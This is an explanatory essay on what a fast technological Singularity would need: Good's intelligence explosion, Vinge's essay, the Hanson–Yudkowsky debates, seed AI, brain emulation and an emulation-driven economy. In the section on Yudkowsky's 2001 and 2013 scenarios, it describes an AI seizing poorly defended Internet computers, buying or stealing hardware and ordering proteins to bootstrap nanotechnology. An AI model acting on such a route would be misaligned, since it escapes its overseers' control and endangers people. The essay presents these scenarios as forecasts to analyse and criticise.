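# What a fast Singularity would require: a seed AI, a copied human mind or a whole economy

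## What the question asks and where it came from

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence drives technological change too fast for people to follow or steer. Those who expect one usually think it will begin when machines become better than people at designing machines, because machines could then improve their successors themselves. Since the 1990s, programmers, economists and science fiction writers have disagreed about how much would have to exist before this could happen quickly. Some think one program with a few technical skills would be enough. Others would start from a working copy of a human mind, and still others think nothing much smaller than the world economy can improve that fast.

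Takeoff is the rise from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. A fast takeoff lasts between a few hours and about a year, while a slow one lasts many years or decades. Unless otherwise stated, takeoff in this section means a rise in capability, which is the range and difficulty of the problems that machines can solve.

A seed AI is an AI, possibly below human level overall, that can redesign itself and use each gain to make the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) expected such a system to improve itself until it could decide for itself what to do next.

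Whole brain emulation means building a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that brain would. Writers in the 1990s mostly called this uploading. The builders would need very good scans and a great deal of computing power, but not a theory of intelligence, because they would be copying a design that already works.

### Good's argument and Vinge's essay

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker, gave the idea of runaway machine intelligence its standard form. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that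 an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.

Good was partly answering a remark that the computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had made on British television in 1962. Bowden saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because people can more easily make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be a poor investment, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. He gave no calculation to support that estimate.

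The word "unquestionably" is stronger than Good's premises justify. A machine that can design a better machine may take an hour or ten years to do it, and the next improvement may be harder to find than the last. Good's definition also compares the machine with any one person, but computers are the work of teams, companies and their suppliers. A machine could outthink each engineer at a chip company without outdoing the company as a whole. Much of the later disagreement about how large the system must be starts from this difference between one person and an organization.

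Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the Singularity its name in the modern sense. In a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways in which it might come about:

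- computers that "wake up" with more than human intelligence
- large computer networks that do so together with their users
- interfaces so close that the person using the computer counts as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human brain.

Vinge argued by analogy that the change would be fast. Animals adapt to new problems about as fast as natural selection works, while people can simulate possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would open a similar gap, "perhaps in the blink of an eye". He admitted that he had only analogies for what would happen in the days or months after the first superhuman machine. These analogies give some reason to expect a large change, but very little reason to expect it within days instead of decades, since his main example, the rise of humankind,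 was slow by any human measure.

Vinge also distinguished weak superhumanity, a mind of human quality that runs faster, from strong superhumanity, a mind that is better as well as faster. He doubted that speed alone could produce the strong kind, because a dog's mind run for a thousand years of dog time might never arrive at one human insight. This matters for brain emulation because an unmodified emulation on a faster computer is only the weak kind.

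He allowed that the Singularity might never come. In the failure he described, engineers cannot automate the design work that increasingly complex hardware demands, so hardware stops improving and no machine ever wakes up. This is an early example of a bottleneck, an input or task that limits total progress however fast everything else becomes.

### The discussion of 1998

Five years later the economist Robin Hanson tried to get the idea examined properly. He complained that conversations about the Singularity ranged too widely to test any part of it. For what became *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), he invited 34 people to comment, including Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky. Thirteen of the 34 commented. Vinge replied to them, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join a debate on the Extropians email list, a forum for people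 with high hopes for future technology.

In the surviving posts from that debate, by Hal Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge committed to only two claims. He held that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued technical progress, and that the progress that follows it would be harder for people to understand than any before. For planning, he distinguished three outcomes: no Singularity (or none that anyone could recognise), a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. He gave no durations for these terms, but Yudkowsky expected the Singularity between one hour and one year after the first AI with more than human scientific ability.

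Vinge then ranked some scenarios by likelihood, though he called it foolish to bet. The most likely, he thought, was a very hard, or sudden, takeoff in a finely distributed system, one made up of many small computing processes rather than a single machine. Second, at the opposite extreme, was no Singularity at all, because programmers never learn to manage the complexity of large software. Two scenarios tied for third. One was intelligence amplification, in which people become superhuman with the help of computers. The other was "Metaman", in which human society and its machines together form something like one large organism, probably by a very gentle takeoff.

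This openness frustrated Hanson. He wrote on 11 September that many people expected big, fast change, but few agreed on what the change would be or why they expected it, so no single view got enough criticism to improve. When Vinge declined to be tied to one scenario, Hanson gave up on him as the focus of the debate. In Hanson's reading, Vinge had strong opinions about speed but neither built them into his concept nor defended them.

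The nearest thing to a coherent case for explosive growth that Hanson could find was an earlier calculation of Yudkowsky's. Suppose that researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and that at some point the researchers are themselves computers of human ability. They take two years over the next doubling. Now they think twice as fast, so the doubling after that needs two years of their own time but only one calendar year. The next takes six months, then three, and the total comes to

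2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

at the end of which, on paper, speed is infinite.

Hanson objected to the assumption that makes the series converge, that progress speeds up in proportion to the thinking devoted to it. He argued that the human population had tripled since 1930, but the doubling time of computer hardware had not shrunk to match. No one would expect that time to halve if the number of computer researchers doubled the following year. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the calculation to illustrate positive feedback, not as a realistic forecast. It left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and, in his view, gains in the quality of thought rather than its speed.

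Neither man persuaded the other, but their exchange produced a question that researchers can address with data: how much faster does the technology improve when research effort doubles?

### A roomful of equipment, one mind or the planet

The smallest proposed requirement is a seed AI. Its hardware would fit in a room, and it could have few abilities as long as they included those needed to rewrite itself. In *Singularity Analysis*, a response to the 1998 discussion, Yudkowsky argued that this would be enough because skill at designing minds is the only skill that feeds back on itself.

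A human mind would be a larger thing to build. Good guessed that simulating every neuron of "a whole man" might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars for each artificial neuron, which implies ten billion of them. He doubted that more than about £100 million would be available before someone had built the machine. He called this sum a "millikeynes", after an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. In 1998 Vinge saw a special virtue in uploading, because it avoids most of the arguments that machine intelligence is impossible. Its weakness for his purposes was that the simplest version yields only a human mind running at a higher clock speed.

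The largest candidate is the whole economy. Hanson argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that even a spectacular gain in one part of a complex device usually does little for the whole, so rapid growth has to come from many parts improving together. Damien Sullivan, another participant in 1998, reached a similar view for a different reason. He had heard that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747. If so, firms and markets have long produced things that no single mind can grasp, and they are the existing superhuman intelligence that a new one would have to beat.

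The following spring, members of the Extropians list guessed at how big the economy would have to be. Billy Brown (1999), in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, wrote that sustaining an industrial civilisation takes hundreds of thousands of specialists, and probably several million people if its technology is to advance. In a later post, *RE: Geniebusters* (1999), he wrote that if manufacturers could build goods atom by atom, the system needed to make "anything" would shrink from a large nation to a small one, or to a large city. Lyle Burkhead (1999), in *Re: Geniebusters*, thought that something like a programmable machine tool would be enough for a fixed list of products of moderate size, but that a box that could make literally anything would have to be a society. None of these estimates rests on a calculation, but Burkhead was plainly right that the answer depends on what has to be made.

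### Distinctions that change the answer

Something can be sufficient for a fast Singularity without being necessary. On Vinge's account, any one of his four routes would be enough, and none is needed if another succeeds. Similarly, even if a brain emulation could start a runaway, nobody would necessarily have to build one, and if scanning a brain proved hopeless, the prospects of a seed AI would be no worse. By contrast, to claim that a fast Singularity requires a whole economy is to claim that nothing smaller would be enough. One small system that rapidly improved itself would refute that claim. A long history of progress coming from whole economies cannot prove it, because until recently progress had no other possible source.

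An AI may need to reproduce a thing itself, or it may only need to be able to use or buy it. Burkhead pressed Brown on this in April 1999, asking where a nanotechnology fabricator's sealed environment would come from, and where the factory that made that environment would get its machines. Brown (1999), in another message titled *RE: Geniebusters*, found the question a bit silly, since people would assemble the biggest fabricators by hand. Both had a point, because Burkhead was asking what it takes to be self-sufficient and Brown was considering what it takes to get started. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: making microsingularities*, assumed that a new AI could buy things in its first days, and allowed three or four days for deliveries by courier.

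An AI that buys chips from a factory doesn't have to reproduce the factory, but its hardware can grow no faster than the factory delivers. If it starts with 10,000 chips and receives 1,000 a week, its hardware takes ten weeks to double, then twenty weeks to double again, then forty. Growth therefore slows when a runaway should speed up. The AI can avoid this slowdown by getting more out of each chip or by helping the factory expand, though in the second case the factory's own suppliers limit its growth. Autarky, which means producing everything one needs without trade, became a subject of its own in the later debate between Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2013).

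A takeoff in capability also differs from a takeoff in physical output, the goods, power stations and factories that an economy produces. Machines might go from proving ordinary theorems to proving ones no mathematician can follow within a month, while world production hardly changed. Finney expected something similar in 1998. He suggested that new ideas would leave the laboratories far faster than society could absorb them, and that economic growth might then be the wrong measure of progress. Hanson replied that this was nothing new, since there had always been more ideas than people could use, and how fast people could absorb change had long been one of the limits on growth.

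The same events can count as fast by one measure and not by the other. Hanson estimated that if computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its usual rate, the economy would double perhaps every two years, which is growth of about 41 per cent a year. At 3 per cent a year, an economy takes more than twenty years to double. Hanson was still not sure that a two-year doubling was fast enough to be what Vinge had in mind.

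## The case that a seed AI with a few abilities is enough

Yudkowsky made his case for a seed AI in reply to Max More, a philosopher who took part in the 1998 discussion. More was sure that people would eventually build a human-level AI, but he doubted that it would immediately become drastically more intelligent. Yudkowsky answered in *Singularity Analysis* that a program able to redesign its own software would probably not stop at the human level, and that it might start improving itself well below that level. In this section, takeoff means a rise in capability. The argument involves physical output only through nanotechnology, which Yudkowsky expected to follow.

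### Intelligence, efficiency and power

The argument uses three quantities. Power is the AI's raw computing power. Efficiency is how much intelligence its software gets out of a given amount of power. Intelligence includes skill at improving software, and therefore the AI itself. A gain in intelligence lets the AI make its code more efficient, which makes it more intelligent on the same hardware and helps it find the next improvement. Yudkowsky treated power as roughly fixed in the short term, with the entire Internet as the upper limit. Power would grow over months as chips improved, and jump only once the AI could advance hardware technology itself.

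The loop can stall if a gain in intelligence yields only a small gain in efficiency, because the next gain in intelligence is then smaller still. The AI might get past this by running ten times more slowly, which would let it search ten times as widely. Yudkowsky thought this could fail if the obstacle lay in the program's design.

For that reason, Yudkowsky thought the decisive ability was understanding program architecture, meaning what the parts of a program do and how they fit together. An AI with this understanding can write new abilities for itself, or write a better AI, rather than only speed up the routines it already has, including the ones that do the speeding up. He therefore expected an AI's progress to stall just before it gained this understanding. Its intelligence would then rise sharply from below human level, quickly pass it, and stop rising only once it was high enough to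 develop new technology fast. He called it "just a guess" that architecture was the last bottleneck.

More's doubt has some force here, as Yudkowsky admitted. All humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, and that level might be a barrier for any mind. Yudkowsky replied that people do not redesign their own brains. Genes set up a process that wires the brain, and the finished brain cannot go back and improve that process. Because the human level was reached without such feedback, it is a poor guide to where a process with feedback would stop. This is a good answer to the idea of a universal barrier, but it gives no positive reason to expect the loop to keep going. If no brain has ever redesigned itself, there is no example of the loop at work.

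Yudkowsky did not know how much hardware a seed AI would need. A crude one might take a hundred times the computing power of a human brain. Once it learned to use its hardware as efficiently as a brain does, it would need only 1 per cent of the machine to match its old level of intelligence, and it could use the rest to improve further. Programmers might instead reach human ability with a tenth of a brain's power. That AI would have no spare capacity, so it might have to wait longer to improve, staying at human level through two or three doublings of computing power, or ten years at most.

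### Programming skill and the example of EURISKO

Yudkowsky thought a seed AI could do without most of the human abilities that programmers hardly use, such as walking or recognising faces, because they wouldn't help it improve itself. He also thought that people are naturally bad at programming, and in *The Plan to Singularity* he compared the human programmer to a blind painter. The visual cortex, the brain region that processes sight, lets a person turn an object over in the mind without doing any geometry, but no region does the same for code.

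An AI could have what he called a "codic cortex", a module that perceives code as directly as people perceive shapes. It could watch large stretches of a program as they ran, which would make errors easy to find. It could also combine deliberate thought with fast, exact calculation. His example was a mind made up of the chess champion Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him. Such a player could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and examine a million moves in a fraction of a second. So an AI with only part of a human mind might equal a human programmer, and one with a whole human mind would be far better than human.

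Yudkowsky could point to one working program, EURISKO, which the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat had written around 1980. It searched for new ideas using heuristics, or rules of thumb, and it could change the way it searched by applying them to its own heuristics. Yudkowsky called it the best existing example of a seed AI, and of any AI, because it had done things that no human had done, in fields from game-playing to chip design. Its acknowledged weakness was that it could not program new domains for itself. Yudkowsky saw this as a precedent for the bottleneck he expected at architecture.

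Lenat concluded instead that architecture is overrated and that AI programs learn slowly because they know so little, according to a passage by Hanson in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), an essay comparing the two men's predictions. He then founded Cyc, a project to enter facts about the world by hand as logical statements. EURISKO lacked both a deep understanding of programs and a broad knowledge of the world, so we can't tell from its history which lack held it back. That history is better evidence that a self-modifying program can stall than that one with a better grasp of architecture would keep improving.

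### From an industry to a private team

Yudkowsky at first expected that building the seed AI would take far more than a few programmers, because he thought a true mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding. He wanted it finished by 2010, before anyone could build nanotechnological weapons capable of wiping out humanity, and he thought a private effort would probably be too slow. He proposed that volunteers develop the core of the AI openly, as they had developed the Linux operating system, and that an industry grow up around it. The first product would only help programmers find errors and write software more cheaply. By his figure, information technology accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States, so he expected companies to adopt the AI and pay for its improvement.

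After he and others founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he added a note that withdrew much of this. He now thought an AI industry might be unnecessary, and planned for a small private research team to design the seed AI in three stages. He kept the older strategy as a fallback. The change was based on theory. He said he now understood seed AI better, and he referred readers to a new version of his design document, not to a working program. In both versions, he estimated only what people would need to build the seed AI, not what it would need afterwards.

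### The list of May 2001

In May 2001 Spike Jones, a member of the Extropians list, asked whether a seed AI built that year would find enough computers in the world for anything but a slow Singularity. In his reply, *Re: making microsingularities*, Yudkowsky gave a very short list of technologies that would take an AI from software to physical power:

- the computers already on the Internet, many of them poorly defended
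- commercial services that make DNA and protein to order
- a solution to protein folding
- nanotechnology, which would follow from the other three.

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In 2001 nobody could reliably work out the shape from the chain. Yudkowsky reasoned that an AI that could do this could order proteins that worked as tiny machines, and use them to start building the kind of nanotechnology that the engineer K. Eric Drexler had proposed. In Drexler's proposal, molecular machines assemble goods atom by atom. Apart from couriers, the list contains no transport, mines, power stations or factories. The AI would rely on the existing ones until it no longer needed them.

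He also argued that the answer to Jones could not be a slow Singularity. Either the world's computers were enough and the takeoff would be fast, or they were not and the AI would just "hum around" with no significant effect on society. In a 2008 passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, Yudkowsky similarly argued that a self-improving AI would either peter out or go "FOOM", his word for a sudden local takeoff, because a gradual rise would require an improbably exact law of diminishing returns.

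Yudkowsky (2013) later treated this as an open research question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asking how much an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to obtain a larger, faster or better-designed mind. He sketched three possibilities. In a "fizzle", returns fall so quickly that millions of copies of a genius achieve only a little more than one copy would. In a "combustion", which he attributed roughly to Hanson, AIs gradually take over the world's intellectual work, and economic growth speeds up as they do. In an "explosion", one AI reinvests its gains quickly, without waiting for new chip factories.

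Yudkowsky cited human evolution as evidence for the third possibility. In an account he admitted was simplified, he argued that our ancestors did not need exponentially more time for each large gain in mental ability. He also argued that people could not use the gains from farming or science to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could make comparable improvements to itself. In his scenario, the AI first rewrites its software, or buys or steals access to far more hardware. By the time those gains run out, it is intelligent enough to predict protein structures, and it orders custom proteins to develop nanotechnology, much as in his 2001 scenario.

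### What happened after protein folding

In November 2020 AlphaFold 2, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, predicted most of the structures in the field's main blind test about as accurately as laboratory measurements. DeepMind then published the program, and by 2022 it had released predicted structures for about 200 million proteins. By then the Internet's computers were far more powerful than in 2001, and laboratories still sold DNA and protein to order. So everything on the list except the last item was available. Almost six years after the blind test, nobody has built Drexler's kind of nanotechnology.

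This refutes the idea that structure prediction was the one important step missing between mail-order biology and nanotechnology. Thousands of biologists have been able to predict structures for years. Structure prediction is also a poor sign of general intelligence. In the 2013 scenario, an AI solves the problem after vastly improving itself, but AlphaFold predicts structures without being able to hold a conversation. DeepMind trained it on a public archive of structures that experimenters had measured over about fifty years. The 2001 list left out this contribution from the outside world.

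AlphaFold does not refute the claim that a seed AI would be enough. Yudkowsky was writing about a superhuman mind that would choose its own next step, while AlphaFold is a narrow tool, and people decide what to do with its results. AlphaFold also starts with a chain of amino acids and predicts its shape, whereas someone designing a molecular machine has to decide which parts would do the job, find chains that fold into those parts, make the parts assemble, and work out why the first attempt failed. Researchers have since used AI to design many new proteins, but a working protein is still far from a machine that builds other machines.

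But this defence makes the list less impressive. If the AI has to use its superior intelligence to design the machines, solving protein folding is only a small part of what it needs, and the estimate of three or four days covers little more than delivery times. Nobody knows how many rounds of building and testing the design would take.

Loosemore (2011) discussed the same difficulty for an AI that wants better hardware in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*. Some experiments may be slow for everyone, such as those that require waiting for a silicon crystal to grow. A more intelligent experimenter might find a quick small-scale test that makes the wait unnecessary. Loosemore thought an explosion very likely, but conceded that nobody can fully know in advance whether such a test can be found.

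Loosemore agreed with Yudkowsky that the one prerequisite is an AI able to understand its own design, but he set a higher standard. He thought an AI good enough to be a general household servant would be insufficient because it could not work in an AI laboratory. He also did not expect a lone inventor to build the AI required. If the first such AI needed a supercomputer, he thought the world could perhaps build hundreds of copies with a massive effort, but probably not a million within a couple of years. On this account, the smallest sufficient system is close to a whole, well-trained human mind.

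### A compact algorithm that nobody has found

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes took nearly the opposite view of hardware and teams. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he expected superintelligence to come from a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody had yet discovered, not from large language models, which learn to produce text by imitating enormous amounts of human writing. He offered the human brain as proof that such an algorithm exists. Its outer layer, the cortex, has about 100 million similar repeating units, and the design of the whole brain must fit in a rather small genome. Yet people with this one design have invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors on the savannah needed.

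Byrnes used the same example to explain why the AI would need few abilities at the start. A person who takes up industrial design learns the job with the brain they already have. An AI with the right learning algorithm could learn new fields the same way, so its builders would not have to give it skills in programming, robotics and chemistry one at a time.

He guessed that one gaming graphics card could run a mind of human level at human speed, and could even train it from nothing. He expected most of the difficulty to lie in getting the new approach to do anything impressive at all. From there, he expected superintelligence to take between zero and 30 person-years of research. He contrasted this with the millions of person-years that AI 2027, a detailed forecast based on language models, allows for the same gap. He expected the transition to take at most two years, and did not rule out that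 a single training run would be enough.

Unlike Yudkowsky, Byrnes did not consider self-improvement necessary for a fast takeoff. He argued that by the time an AI is good at AI research, its builders have already found the general ability that makes it good at everything else. The AI might then improve itself, but this would only shorten an already short period. His version therefore needs a seed in the sense of a small program that grows by learning, but not one that redesigns itself.

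One objection, which Byrnes associated with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that engineers can add speed, size and copying to an algorithm before its design reaches human level, so AI would pass the human level gradually. Byrnes replied that this would require something to hold progress back for years after the approach had started to look promising, and he could not think what that would be. In July 2026 he added that the long series of small algorithmic improvements to language models, so far as it is real, comes from their dependence on data and computing power, a dependence that a brain-like AI would not share.

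The brain is good evidence that human intelligence does not require a data centre. It is weaker evidence that engineers could reproduce its algorithm on one graphics card, and we can learn very little from it about how long they would need to make a first version work well. The central idea of a language model also fits into a few pages, but engineers have spent years improving how well such models work. Byrnes noted that neuroscientists cannot agree on how the cortex works, despite decades of research and billions of dollars. He thought human-level AI was probably 5 to 25 years away.

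The versions of the argument differ a good deal in what they require someone to build and what they assume already exists.

| Version | What someone has to build | What the outside world supplies |
|---|---|---|
| *Singularity Analysis* | A program that understands program architecture, possibly below human level otherwise | Programmers for the first version, and hardware from one supercomputer up to a share of the Internet |
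| *The Plan to Singularity*, first version | The same, by way of an open AI architecture | Volunteers, companies and paying customers in many countries |
| *Re: making microsingularities* | A seed AI that can solve protein folding and use the solution to make nanotechnology | The Internet's computers, laboratories, couriers and money |
| Loosemore | An AI that can work as a researcher in an AI laboratory | Large investments by governments and companies, and perhaps supercomputers |
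| *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* | An AI that gains enough from each improvement to make the next, without new chip factories | Servers to buy or steal, and laboratories that take orders online |
| *Foom & Doom 1* | One general learning algorithm, with up to 30 person-years of further work | Existing chips and about 100,000 published papers on the brain |

These systems are small only because a large economy has already produced the hardware, so none of them has to make its own chips before it takes off.

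### How the predictions compare with Hanson's

Nobody has built a seed AI, so the argument has had no direct test. But Yudkowsky and Hanson made many smaller predictions in their debates and writings between 2008 and 2013. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares these with later events by asking whose followers would have been more surprised.

Yudkowsky did better on two of the clearer questions. He gave Cyc almost no chance of success, while Hanson thought it promising, and today's leading AI systems don't use it. Yudkowsky also expected AI to arrive before whole brain emulation, while Hanson thought emulation slightly more likely to come first. Both men were so unsure about dates that the author gave the second question little weight.

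The author awarded three other questions to Hanson. Two of them concern whether AI projects could use each other's work. Yudkowsky expected AIs to differ so much that they could hardly exchange what they had learned, and he expected an AI's improvements to itself to stay with that AI. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they have in most technologies, and sharing to become easier. Most of the field has since settled on neural networks, and largely on one type, the transformer, so an improvement made for text often also helps with speech or images. A seed AI is less likely to get far ahead of the rest of the world if its rivals can quickly copy its improvements.

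The last of the three was computing power. Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter much more than hardware, and estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a human's. Between 2012 and 2020, however, the computing power used in training runs doubled about every six months, and the essay's author judged that this increase was nearly always key to the better results. Overall, the author put Hanson a little ahead, but could see a case for anything from a draw to a clear win for him.

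Readers of the essay disputed several of these judgments. One sided with Yudkowsky on shared learning, because companies usually train each new language model from scratch. Another answered that researchers can merge models by averaging their internal numbers if the models share the early part of their training. The first reader thought this condition ruled out most large models. A third argued that the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer would have helped researchers in 2008 more than a shipment of modern chips.

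The essay's author replied to some of this with figures for 2012 to 2020. Better algorithms had cut the computing needed for a given result in image recognition by a factor of 44, more than the fall in the price of computing. But the computing used in a training run had grown more than 10,000-fold, mostly because companies spent much more. Another reader objected that the factor of 44 came from one narrow measure and did not amount to general progress in software.

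Both men could also point to evidence about the value of human knowledge. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play the board game Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Yudkowsky regarded this as strong evidence that a well-designed AI can do without accumulated human knowledge. Hanson called it very small evidence, because his view had always allowed for narrow tools that improve quickly. GPT-4, a far more general system, learned from a large share of everything people have written. The essay leaves the question open.

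The result on computing power does the most damage to the seed AI argument, which relies on a system that fits in a room. Human researchers, working without a seed AI, needed enormous amounts of hardware to reach even the AI of 2023. A better algorithm might need less, and Byrnes's case depends on that possibility. He accepted that language models require huge data centres but argued that this is irrelevant to a different kind of algorithm. He may be right, but then the growth of computing since 2012 cannot support his case either, and his estimate of one graphics card depends on how well he has understood the brain.

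## The case for copying a whole human mind

Byrnes treated the brain as proof that a compact learning algorithm exists, but someone would still have to discover it. Other forecasters proposed copying the brain instead, which wouldn't require that discovery. When they first proposed this, the human mind was the only known system that did research. A faithful copy would have all the abilities that research needs, even if nobody could list them, whereas the designer of a seed AI has to guess which ones matter.

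In this section, takeoff means a rise in capability, except in Hanson's emulation economy, where it means a rise in physical output.

The best-known plan is Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which followed a workshop in Oxford with specialists in neuroscience, scanning and computing. It defines an emulation as a model that reproduces the brain's internal workings, and a simulation as one that only has to reproduce the results. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't. A copied researcher would have to be an emulation, because research keeps raising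 problems that nobody has written about.

### From a brain to a program

In the first step, scanning, technicians chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice under a microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, so the workshop's participants wanted images that show details as small as 5 nanometres. In the second step, translation, software traces every neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals) and estimates how each part behaves. In the last step, simulation, a computer runs the resulting model, updating the state of every part thousands of times a second.

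Sandberg and Bostrom argued that the builders need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules for how those parts change from moment to moment, not a theory of intelligence. For example, if rhythmic firing helps the brain tie ideas together, a correct model of the neurons will produce the rhythm whether or not the programmers know what it is for. Sandberg and Bostrom conceded that the builders need some understanding to know which data to collect and how to test the result.

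The plan also assumes the builders can ignore everything below a certain size. Programmers can emulate an old computer without modelling the electric currents in its chips, because only the ones and zeros affect the result. Turbulent water has no such cut-off, and nobody can predict its large movements without following the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that emulation would be infeasible if the brain is like turbulent water in this respect.

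They listed eleven levels of detail, from brain modules down to quantum physics. The table gives their estimates for running one human brain in real time at four of these levels. The years are when enough processing power would cost $1 million, first if it improved as fast as supercomputers and then if it improved at the slower rate of ordinary computers.

| Level | What the model keeps track of | Operations per second | Memory in terabytes | Earliest year |
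|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking network | Connections between neurons, and when each neuron fires | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019 or 2042 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, currents and voltages within each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033 or 2068 |
| 6. Metabolome | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 1 million | 2044 or 2087 |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and motion of every molecule | 10⁴³ | 310 trillion | 2111 or 2201 |

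In an informal poll, most people at the workshop expected an emulation to need levels 4 to 6. The computing power required varies ten-million-fold across that range. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014) summarises the physicist Richard Jones's argument that an emulation would have to go down to the molecular level and is therefore infeasible.

The figure for level 4 also seems to contain an error. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10¹⁵ connections, 1,000 updates a second and ten operations per update, which multiply to 10¹⁹, not 10¹⁸. The larger number agrees with the web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, in which Zanichelli and colleagues put the requirement at about 10¹⁹ operations per second and 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes of memory. One of the leading AI chips of 2025 holds 288 gigabytes, so the memory alone would take roughly 3,500 to 10,400 of them. That is far more than Byrnes's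 single graphics card, but the largest AI data centres already have many more chips.

Copying the brain without understanding it probably wastes a lot of hardware. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes an estimate, from comparing narrow AI tasks with narrow neural ones, that 10¹⁵ operations per second exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity. If that is right, even a level 4 emulation uses at least a thousand times more computing than its thinking requires. Removing this waste later could save a lot of computing, which affects how fast a takeoff could be.

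Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part in the workshop, later denied that the document was a roadmap. In *Randal Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview published by MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), he complained that the document dealt almost entirely with scanning the brain's structure. It did not explain how to work out what an unknown component does, which engineers call system identification. A scan may show that two neurons touch without showing how strongly one drives the other. The recent work on worms supports his criticism.

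### What has to come with the brain

A brain without a body would receive no signals and could do nothing. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a fairly crude body would be enough at first, with simple models of muscles, breathing and hormones. The builders could create its surroundings with video game software. People often fail to notice when an object changes length by 20 per cent, so the scenery need not be exact. Even a world that convinced all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations per second, less than a thousandth of the level 4 estimate. A newly started emulation might still have to learn to use its body. Sandberg and Bostrom also expected a human mind to find a crude world confining, which would be a problem for a researcher who was supposed to work there for years.

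Training is harder to imitate. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished a "species generic" emulation, which behaves and learns as humans do, from an individual one, which keeps most of a particular person's memories and skills. Only an individual emulation would be ready to do research, because a generic one would need an education first. At a hundred times human speed, twenty years of schooling would take about ten weeks, but the teachers would have to be just as fast.

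An emulated researcher also needs colleagues. A thousand copies of one neuroscientist would know a lot about neurons but little about making chips, so the builders would have to scan people from many fields. Hanson's argument that progress depends on trade between specialists would still apply to the copies. Emulations would also reproduce human limitations. In the 1998 discussion with Finney and colleagues, Sullivan remarked that most human intelligence goes into the overhead of being human, including seeing, talking and dealing with office politics.

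### Hanson's emulation economy

In *Emulations Go Foom*, a November 2008 blog post from his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson expected dozens of groups to try to build an emulation once an attempt with even a 1 per cent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail. When one succeeded, he could not see how it would be much more than a year ahead of its rivals, because there are only so many ways to emulate a brain and the news would attract enormous investment. The leader would then try to make its emulation cheaper, and Hanson expected it to cut the cost by several orders of magnitude quite easily before further savings became hard to find.

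Some project would begin selling emulations once they cost less than the wages of people in a profession whose members it could scan. Regulators and customers might take months or years to accept them. Hanson expected emulations to then speed up the whole world economy, because the supply of workers would no longer depend on raising children. Today, a country that doubles its machines without doubling its workers gets much less than twice the output. If factories can make the computers that emulated workers run on, machines and workers can double together.

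Hanson based his estimate of the speed on earlier changes in economic growth. By his figures, the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and every 1,000 years under farming, and it has doubled roughly every 15 years since industry took over. The first change made growth about 250 times faster, and the second about 67 times. A third change of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. If the economy doubled every month, it would be about 4,000 times larger after a year.

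This would be a fast takeoff in physical output, spread across many companies and countries with no single project in control. The mechanism is plausible, but the estimated growth rate is weakly supported because it rests on two earlier changes, neither of which involved copying workers. An economy can double in a month only if its chip factories and power stations also double in a month, and companies now take years to build them. Copied engineers could speed up the planning, but we can't tell from Hanson's historical pattern how quickly anyone could build the factories and power stations.

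### Shulman's reply

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, replied in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008) that the leading project could use its first emulations to improve emulation itself. It could scan and copy its own best engineers, and each improvement the copies made to the software would let the same computers run more copies or run them faster. The large, easy savings that Hanson predicted would then suddenly increase the leader's research staff.

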